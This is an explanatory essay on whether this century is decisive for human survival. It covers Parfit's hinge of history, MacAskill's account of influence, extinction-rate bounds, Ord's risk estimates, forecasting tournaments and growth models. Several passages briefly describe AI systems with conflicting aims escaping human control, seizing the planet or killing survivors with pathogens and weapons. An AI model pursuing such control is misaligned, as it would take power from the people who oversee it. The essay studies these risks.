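# Is this century decisive for human survival? The case for and the case against

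## What does it mean to say that this century is decisive?

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most important time in history. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). Supporters usually argue that humanity has recently gained the technology to destroy itself but not yet the technology to make itself safe, for instance by settling other planets. Most of the debate has taken place among moral philosophers and within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, an entry on the movement's discussion site, lists Parfit, the philosopher Toby Ord and the essayist Holden Karnofsky as explicit supporters, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), as arguably implicit ones.

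"Most important" has several meanings here, and evidence for the claim in one sense can be no evidence at all for it in another.

### Parfit's claim and Sagan's time of perils

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the ethics of future generations the most important part of moral theory because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and briefly explained why. He argued that the discoveries of the last two centuries had changed the world faster than ever before, and that people would soon have even greater powers, including the power to transform themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

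He gave the boldest version in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, a debating society. By then he thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. If so, only humanity can give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and he warned that "we could blow it, we could end it." The present may then be the critical period for the universe as well as for one species.

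In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill points out that Parfit asserts all this in his books without arguing for it. MacAskill, who rejects the claim in the form he gives it, finds one argument in the talk: a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and the danger will be less critical once people have spread out.

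MacAskill believes that the astronomer Carl Sagan influenced Parfit. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a sequence of events that may have happened on many worlds. Life begins, intelligence evolves, and the inhabitants discover laws of nature that let them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations place limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils". Others perish. Sagan defined "now" as the few centuries centred on the year in which someone reads his book. In that period, a species has for the first time become able to wipe itself out and to travel to other planets. He added that a visitor dropped onto the Earth at a random moment would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving in it. But the visitor would be just as unlikely to arrive in any other stretch of a few centuries in the planet's 4.5 billion years, so the argument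 that this one matters has to rest on the two new abilities.

### What is at stake

Sagan and Parfit wrote mainly about extinction, the death of all humans with no successors. Later writers use the wider term existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. A civilisation that stagnated forever, or that collapsed and never recovered, would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if people were still alive. Extinction risk and existential risk can therefore differ a good deal in size. MacAskill thinks a large asteroid is more likely to cause a collapse without recovery than to kill everyone, though he expects survivors would very probably rebuild, since agriculture arose independently in several places and industry followed within thousands of years.

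Whether such losses outweigh everything else depends on how much the distant future counts. Longtermism is the view that how good our options are depends mainly on their effects on the far future. It is easy to confuse with the hinge hypothesis because the same people tend to hold both. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) guessed that many longtermists he knew would put the chance that this century is the most influential of all above 30%. But a longtermist can reject the hinge hypothesis. She may think this century is merely one of the better times to act, or that it has a small chance of being the best one and the stakes are large enough for that chance to matter. Or she may see nothing useful to do today and save her money for people who will see something useful to do later.

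### Four claims

People who call the present decisive may have any of these in mind:

1. Existential risk is high now.
2. Existential risk is higher now than it will be later.
3. Events now settle much of the long-run future.
4. A unit of resources does more good now than at any other time.

If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 10% in this century and in every later one, risk would be high, but the present would be no more dangerous than any other time, and the danger would never end. Humanity could expect to survive only about nine more centuries. MacAskill notes that in such a world the usual reason for placing an enormous value on preventing extinction no longer applies, because there is no very long future to protect. If the risk instead rose to 20% in the next century, that century might well be more important than this one.

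If the risk were one in a thousand this century and one in a million in each later century, it would be a thousand times higher now than later, but still low. This century would not be very decisive, because humanity would almost certainly survive it whatever anyone did.

The future can also turn on a single moment when nobody's survival is in doubt. Imagine a world government choosing between two decent constitutions, knowing that no later generation will be able to amend the one it picks. Extinction does not come into it, yet the choice shapes everything afterwards. (Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect AI beyond the human level to bring about a moment of this kind, which writers on the subject call value lock-in.)

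Suppose an asteroid had an even chance of striking the Earth in 1600 and ending human history, and that risk was low ever after. The first three claims would hold, because risk was high and would fall, and humanity's future depended on whether the asteroid hit. The last claim would fail, because nobody in 1600 knew of the danger or could have deflected the asteroid even if they had, so spending a fortune on preventing the impact would have achieved nothing.

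Resources might also do the most good in a century that decides less about the future than others do, because the influence one person can have in a period is different from the combined influence of everyone alive in it. In the example from MacAskill's 2019 post, the twentieth century may have mattered more overall than the seventeenth, but only about a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so one altruist might have had more effect then.

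The number of nuclear warheads is evidence about whether risk is high. To use it as evidence about whether a donation does unusual good, we also need premises about what the donation can change and how many others are already paying for the same work.

### Pivotal times and influential times

MacAskill examines the claim about resources. He defines the influence of a time as the expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources on direct work rather than investing it. Expected good is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results. His 2019 post gives a test for comparing two times. If you could give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at either time, and she had to spend it on direct work, the time you would choose is the more influential one.

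In a model by Philip Trammell, who works on the timing of philanthropy, the good a donor does depends on how much she spends, how quickly the returns diminish as she spends more, and a scale factor for the opportunities available at the time. Only the scale factor represents influence, so an age is not influential merely because it is rich. MacAskill adds that the factor should vary between people as well as times, because a poor farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make a period influential for someone else.

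Under this definition, a person's influence depends on what she could do, whether or not she does it. MacAskill gives the example of someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will go on to do and could talk him out of politics, but chooses not to. She still counts as highly influential because she could have stopped him.

Influence also depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. He lives at a pivotal time, because much of the long-run future could be settled then, but not at an influential one, because he has no way of turning his resources into expected value. This century might likewise be a turning point that we understand so poorly that our money would do more good in the hands of better-informed successors, even if their opportunities were worse.

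MacAskill makes such comparisons using the probabilities of the person deciding now. Suppose a donor gives herself a 60% chance of choosing well, where a good choice is worth 1 unit and a bad one nothing, and thinks a later person would have an 80% chance. By her estimates, the money is worth 0.6 units if she spends it and 0.8 if the later person does, so she should pass it on and be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to do so. The same reasoning applies to opportunities. If her best option today is worth 1 unit, and a later person has a 50% chance of finding one worth 2 and otherwise finds one worth 0.5, the expected value of waiting is 1.25 and she should wait. If the chance of finding the better option were only 10%, waiting would be worth 0.65, less than acting today.

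The philosopher Andreas Mogensen sees a difficulty here. If our own probabilities determine how much expected good an act would do, then the ignorance of people in the past did not reduce the good they could have done. Their ignorance, like their mistaken moral beliefs, only made them less likely to pick the right act. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) suggests asking what a person in the past would have chosen if she had tried to do the most good. Her factual and moral beliefs determine the choice, and ours determine what it was worth. This gives the result MacAskill wants for the hunter-gatherer, who would have put his efforts elsewhere even with the best intentions. The drawback is that influence now measures what a person would have done had she tried, rather than what she could have done.

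Finally, the definition covers only direct spending. If invested money reliably grows, an earlier generation can do more good than a later one with the same amount, by investing it and leaving the later generation a larger sum. Counting investment would therefore bias every comparison towards earlier generations. For MacAskill, investment includes both saving money and using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists.

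Mogensen doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between spending and investing. Spending money on recruiting altruists seems to belong in the same category as spending time on it, yet MacAskill elsewhere treats shaping a society's values through religious institutions as a possible direct opportunity for someone living in 1600. The natural definition of investment, using resources for a distant payoff, would cover nearly everything a longtermist does and so leave no choice between spending and investing. The distinction is clear for a telescope that searches for asteroids (spending) and a portfolio of shares (investment). Education and movement building, which longtermists actually pay for, fall somewhere in between.

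### The next few centuries, or people alive today

Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, while MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests "among the million most influential" as one way to make this exact, and acknowledges that it is somewhat bolder than what Parfit said.

He chose the bolder claim because of what it implies for action. If the decisive moment were to come in 2250, Parfit would be right, but a donor who knew the date would have good reason to let her money grow, or to train successors, until then. She has a reason to spend in her own lifetime only if the opportunities in it are far better than later ones. A claim about "this century" falls between his claim and Parfit's. It leaves partly open whether to spend now, since a decisive event in the 2090s would still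 allow decades of saving. Comparison with earlier ages matters only indirectly, because nobody can send resources back to 1600, though the past may hold clues about how influence changes over time.

Another difference between the two formulations causes more trouble. MacAskill's claim assumes that an astronomical number of people will live, which means that humanity survives. Mogensen objects that if we knew this was true, we would have no urgent reason to reduce the risk of extinction, because we would already know that extinction was not coming soon. Parfit's hinge of history, by contrast, is a time when survival is in doubt and reducing the risk is especially urgent. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone who fears extinction in the near future can accept. MacAskill had seen part of the problem. He thought Parfit would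 endorse the conditional claim that *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, then people alive today are among the most influential ever. He also inferred that Parfit would have given the unconditional claim a probability above 10%, because it is hard to believe that humanity is almost certain to destroy itself.

### Priors, posteriors and Bayes factors

Probabilities like that one run through the whole dispute, and three terms recur. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a body of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule that connects them uses odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

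posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

(A footnote in MacAskill's paper defines the Bayes factor as what are really the posterior odds. His calculations follow the standard definition.)

A bag holds 99 fair coins and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and, without inspecting it, tosses it five times and gets five heads. The prior probability of drawing the two-headed coin is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. Five heads are certain with that coin and have a probability of 1 in 32 with a fair one, so the Bayes factor is 32. The posterior odds are therefore 32 to 99, a probability of about 24%. The tosses are good evidence for the two-headed coin, but the coin is still probably fair. MacAskill's main argument against the hinge hypothesis has the same form. He grants that there is evidence for it but holds that the prior is far too low for that evidence to overcome.

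## Is humanity in more danger now than in earlier centuries?

For most of the human past, only natural events such as an asteroid impact, a vast volcanic eruption, a new disease or a change of climate could have killed everyone. People who speak of a time of perils hold that humanity has since added far larger dangers of its own. To check this, we need to estimate both the natural risk and the risk people now create. We have much better evidence about the natural risk.

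### The natural background

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had posed a high risk of extinction throughout that time, the species would almost certainly have died out by now. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate how high the natural risk could be. Nobody can calculate the rate by counting past human extinctions, because there are none, and adding up the known hazards would leave out any that scientists have not discovered.

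They suppose that the risk is the same every year. If μ is the yearly rate of extinction, the probability of lasting at least t years is

P = e^(−μt)

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" calculates how likely our species was to survive 200,000 years at different annual rates of extinction. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance was about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it was about one in ten. At 1 in 100 million, the paper's baseline, survival was nearly certain. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000 and likely to be below 1 in 87,000.

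These comparisons are Bayes factors. Someone who at first thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 was as probable as a negligible one should think it only a tenth as probable after learning how long humans have lasted. A factor of a million would outweigh most priors.

A longer record gives a tighter bound. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the one-in-ten bound drops to 1 in 870,000 a year. This figure also assumes that the survival of earlier human species counts as part of our own record, although several species of the genus died out. Over a century, the three bounds are roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

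Other evidence is also consistent with a low natural risk of extinction. Estimates from fossils put the extinction rate of mammal species at up to 1.8 per million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years by one recent estimate, which is far too often for the tighter bounds if each one threatened the species. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether the record understates the risk because only survivors can observe it. They found that this would at most double the bounds unless early observers were extremely improbable.

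The method covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Some natural dangers have surely declined, since humans now live almost everywhere and can store food, make vaccines and track asteroids. But if the natural risk was never more than about 0.01% a century, reducing it cannot have made humanity safer by more than that, and any new danger larger than 0.01% a century outweighs the whole gain.

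### Dangers of human making

Nuclear weapons were the first plausible human-made cause of extinction. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the lower of those odds and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, by filling the sky with smoke and cooling the planet. On those assumptions, the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their loosest upper bound on the yearly risk from natural causes, and more than 250 times their tightest.

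Both inputs are uncertain. Kennedy was giving his impression of a crisis he had just been through, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption. Ord himself says that no known scientific pathway leads from an all-out war with today's arsenals to extinction. But the natural bound is so low that the argument works even with much lower inputs. If nuclear war had a 1% chance of breaking out each year, and one such war in 8,700 killed everyone, the risk would match the tightest natural bound. Anyone who thinks nuclear weapons are less dangerous than nature therefore has to be very sure that nuclear war is rare or that some people would always survive it.

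The 200,000-year record of human survival covers natural diseases but not pathogens that people have altered. Ord worries especially about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an existing pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. He thinks laboratories' record of containing pathogens is worse than most people realise. The techniques also spread quickly to people with less skill and more basic equipment. Hardly anyone wants to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that someone will rises as more people become able to.

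The newest potential threat is AI that outperforms people at nearly everything and has aims that conflict with theirs. States have built and used nuclear weapons, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories, but the AI systems that people fear most do not yet exist, so there is no record of them to reason from. Most published estimates still rate AI as the largest risk.

### Ord's one in six

The best known of these estimates come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He estimated the risk from all natural causes combined at 1 in 10,000, from climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from AI at 1 in 10. AI accounts for more than half of his total.

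The figure for natural causes agrees with the survival record. The others are his own judgements after reviewing the science. For AI, he started from a view common among researchers at the time, that machines had about an even chance of surpassing humans at almost every task within the century. He then judged that if they did, humanity had perhaps a one in five chance of losing control of its future. His total allows for people taking the dangers more seriously as they grow; without that response, he would have said about one in three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes the book's warning that the numbers are neither precise nor completely objective, and are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

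Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed the largest risks without giving new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because emissions were well below the worst standard scenarios and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, from 1.5–4.5°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

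He saw changes in both directions on pandemics. Covid had exposed weak institutions, but researchers had produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. The changes in AI were mixed too. Language models learn a great deal about human values from the text they train on, and they are not inherently agents with goals, though he expected people to build agents out of them. But the largest companies in the world had started racing to develop AI. He had mostly rounded his figures to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the four risks had changed enough to alter them.

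### Asking groups of people

One philosopher's judgement is weak evidence for such a large claim, and others have surveyed groups of people. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19%.

Writers often compare the conference's 19% with an estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. The two estimates are for different outcomes, because Rees was talking about the collapse of civilisation, which could leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

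The most careful attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or general existential risk. Participants first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, they also rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard, but it directly rewards knowledge of other people's opinions rather than of the world.

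The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 9%. The two groups disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear war. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

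A summary that the Institute wrote with the researcher Rose Hadshar puts the superforecasters' medians next to Ord's figures:

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% |

The columns measure slightly different things. In the tournament, humanity counted as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, whereas Ord includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential. A world in which machines had taken control but let people live would count only under Ord's definition. That may explain part of the gap on AI, but it can hardly explain why the estimates for pathogens differ by a factor of 330. The two columns nearly agree on nuclear war and natural causes, so most of the disagreement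 about the total is about technologies that are new or still to come.

### Why debate did not close the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants argued for four months, with money on offer for persuading others, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The researchers find this hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence impartially. They find it easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think once there is little risk that events will embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

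The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower risks. Among the AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. That top fifth consisted of five people, so this is weak evidence that better forecasters are less alarmed. Superforecasters did better overall than experts on this measure, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

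Some people blamed the lack of agreement on hurried discussion, so the Institute tried again with 22 people chosen for their opposing views of AI. The Institute's research director described the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). At the start, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. They also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer. The best single question would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the gap.

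Despite these differences, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, and the sceptics gave 30%. So even people who think AI is almost harmless this century can think it quite dangerous in the long run. The two groups' disagreement about timing is the one that matters for the claim that this century in particular is perilous.

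### Checking the forecasters

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more badly. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

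The experts' forecasting record gives little reason to think they are also right about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and their accuracy across all the settled questions was nearly identical. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The correlations between participants' accuracy scores and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero.

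Underestimating AI progress affected the superforecasters' own estimates of extinction risk. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Those who answered gave a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% without that assumption. If progress is faster than they expected, then by their own reasoning their estimate should be several times higher than it was in 2022, though still well below Ord's.

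A larger survey produced an estimate close to that of the tournament's AI specialists. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or some similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Unlike the tournament's participants, the survey's respondents did not have to defend their numbers to anyone.

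### What the numbers are worth

Before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the final outcome are hard to find. Even if humanity survives the next century, its survival will be weak evidence about whose estimate was right. Survival has a probability of 83% on Ord's estimate and 99% if the risk is 1%, a Bayes factor of only about 1.2.

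Humanity's track record since 1945 doesn't help either. Putting those roughly 80 years into the formula for natural extinction gives a one-in-ten bound of nearly 3% a year, a rate that would make extinction within a century almost certain. Everyone's estimate is lower than that. At Ord's rate, humanity had about an 86% chance of surviving from 1945 to the present, so its survival is not evidence that he is badly wrong.

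The medians also depend on who answered, so they do not describe what experts in general believe. People who go to a conference on global catastrophes are likely to think catastrophes probable. In the tournament, according to passages that commenters quoted under the announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted replied. This does not show that those who answered were wrong, since people may join a movement concerned with extinction because they have studied the subject and found it alarming.

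The form of the question may matter even more. When the Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the Institute replied to commenters that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but nobody has measured how much less. If participants' answers shifted a tenth as much as the public's on a logarithmic scale, their estimates would still change by a factor of about four.

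*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the biological dangers it creates, nevertheless treats the tournament as the best available source on those dangers, while noting that the forecasts may be wrong. Both judgements are fair, because the alternatives are smaller, less careful or the work of a single person.

### The missing step from disaster to extinction

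Most people who estimate the probability of extinction say little about how the last survivors would die. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to end the species, a catastrophe would have to remove virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or have children. Sceptical teams in the tournament argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Their opponents replied that an AI could use several means at once, including pathogens and nuclear weapons, or could, without targeting people at all, destroy the conditions they need to live.

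The philosopher David Thorstad makes this kind of criticism in *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series of essays on published risk estimates for climate change, engineered pathogens and AI. He examines the argument for each estimate and usually finds it too weak. He argues that Ord's discussion of climate change gives little support for a figure as high as 1 in 1,000. He also argues that a pathogen would have to be extraordinarily lethal and reach people in isolated places to cause extinction, and that few actors would have both the means and the wish to release one. On AI, he thinks writers have not shown why advanced systems would seek power over humanity.

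Climate change is the best understood of these risks, and estimates of its danger do seem to shrink with further study. Ord, for example, later judged that the risk had fallen. But this is only weak evidence that estimates for pathogens and AI would also shrink if we understood them as well. In the same review, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen, and part of the fall in climate risk came from people cutting emissions rather than from finding that the danger had never existed.

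Defenders of the higher estimates also reply that when a technology is new, not knowing how it could cause extinction is weak evidence that it is safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the dangers of nuclear weapons would have seemed extremely implausible a century ago, and nobody then could have described how a nuclear war might unfold. This argument is a good reason not to put the risk at zero. But it does not help us choose between 0.1% and 10%, because it applies equally to every technology that nobody understands yet, including the many that turn out to be harmless.

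In biology, there is also a safety reason to withhold details, because a full account of how to kill everyone would help somebody who wanted to try. Because of concern about this among its funders, the Institute asked its question on engineered pathogens in a separate questionnaire instead of the main tournament. The concern is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust an estimate without being allowed to see the best evidence for it, if that evidence exists.

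A catastrophe could be existential even if people survived on remote islands, because they might never be able to rebuild or machines might control the rest of the planet. This argument is stronger for AI than for pathogens, because a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would leave no rival to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

### Higher than before 1945, but how high?

Humanity very probably faces more danger of extinction now than before 1945, mainly because the natural risk was so low. Anyone who disagrees would have to be very confident that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, AI and all other inventions together add less than about 0.01% a century, since even a 1% chance that they add 1% would match the natural risk. Forecasts also support this, as even the superforecasters, the less worried group, put the total risk at more than 200 times the natural share. I would not rely on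 their numbers alone, given how much the public's answers changed with the wording. But the conclusion requires only a small probability that the new dangers are serious, and the existence of thousands of nuclear warheads does much to establish that probability.

The current level of risk is much less certain. Median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 1% to 6% in the tournament and reached 19% at the Oxford conference, while the two groups the Institute picked for their disagreement about AI differed by a factor of 250. No record of past cases can narrow this range, and neither forecasters' short-term accuracy nor long discussion has done so. An estimate below 1% is defensible for extinction in the strict sense, particularly for someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive late or doubts that any disaster could reach everyone. Someone who expects machines to surpass people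 soon, and thinks it will be hard to keep control of them, can defend 10% for existential catastrophe. Ord's one in six is a considered judgement near the upper end of the range of these estimates, and any argument that depends on it is at least as uncertain.

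## Could this century settle the long-run future?

A century could determine the distant future without threatening anyone's survival, if it locked in the technologies, institutions or values that every later generation lives with. Some arguments that this century will do so start from plain facts, such as how fast the economy is growing and that humanity lives on only one planet. Others start from AI, which might let some group make its values permanent.

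### Growth that cannot last

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year throughout living memory. In *Limits to growth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued that it cannot keep this up for another 10,000 years. He estimated that if the economy kept doubling about every 15 years, it would be 10^200 times larger by then, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk, *The future of growth*).

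Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), used a slower rate of 2% a year, his estimate of growth in the richest economies. At that rate, output doubles every 35 years:

output after t years = today's output × 1.02^t

After 8,200 years, output would be about 3 × 10^70 times its current level, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. After 10,000 years, the multiple would be about 10^86, or at least 10^16 world economies per atom. Other galaxies are too far away to reach in that time, even at the speed of light. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

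A 2009 post at Econlib, an economics site, had already made the main objection to Hanson: "Economics is about value, not matter." People might one day live in simulated worlds that they value far more than anything made of atoms. Karnofsky reports in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that some of his readers also asked why creativity could not go on improving life without using more materials. This already happens to some extent. The American economy grew by about half in twenty years without using more energy.

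The calculation is not a proof, because no law of physics limits how much people can value an atom. But if the population stayed the same, each person's income would have to be worth 10^86 times what it is today. Hanson doubted that virtual pleasures could be that much better than ordinary life. It seems much more likely that growth will slow, in which case today's rate can last for only a tiny part of any very long future.

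MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. If the future depends on how people handle certain inventions, such as AI or new weapons, a period of rapid invention is more likely to include the ones that matter. He suggests that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should also see at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But if that 10% is divided equally among the hundred centuries in those 10,000 years, the chance for this century is 0.1%.

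Rapid technological change also has a drawback for people who want to shape the distant future, because it makes the success of a long-term plan depend on inventions that nobody can foresee. In a stable world, they can fund slow projects, which should offer unusually good returns because hardly anyone else cares about them.

### One small planet

If humanity ever settles other solar systems, almost everyone who ever lives will live after that happens. People who lived when humanity had only one planet would then be a tiny minority, and MacAskill thinks they may have unusual influence. A single disaster could reach all of them. Their economy is also small compared with what it might become, so a given sum of money is a larger share of total wealth. And they can talk to almost anyone almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years and one across the galaxy takes 100,000.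 He thinks these differences, especially the small size of the economy, should make us considerably more confident that the present is influential.

He then limits the argument in two ways. Spreading out may do little to reduce the largest risks, since an AI system capable of destroying humanity on one planet could probably do so on two. And humanity may stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, because growth in the leading economies appears to be slowing and the population may shrink. Even a civilisation spread across the inner solar system would remain closely connected, as light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. Someone born in 2500 could therefore have much the same advantages as someone alive now.

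### Roodman's model of accelerating growth

To single out this century, we need a reason to expect something dramatic soon. One possible reason is that growth has sped up over the long run. The world's output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to this acceleration for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His estimates of world output start in 10,000 BCE, with four million people each living on the equivalent of $400 a year, and end in 2019. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, his model is

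growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical version of the work, estimates B at 0.55. Doubling the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46%, and each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. Infinitely many doublings take only about 63 years in total, so output reaches infinity on a definite date.

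Roodman hoped that adding chance would make this result less absurd. He borrowed the mathematics economists use to price financial options, which let a plague or a lucky invention push history off course. He then simulated 10,000 histories, and the real record stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. But when he ran the model forward from 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it would never come was 1 in 10^69.

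A larger economy might grow faster because people can share ideas without using them up. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 units to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the society is.

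Roodman thinks the prediction of infinite output shows that the model omits something that matters when growth is very fast, such as the time people take to adopt inventions. When he added to the model natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that human history is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that output might soar or plunge.

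There are good reasons to distrust the date. The ancient figures are rough, and Roodman quotes this line from a widely used source of population estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For each date in the data, he also fitted the model to only the earlier data and compared its prediction with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while the four values since 1990 were low. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

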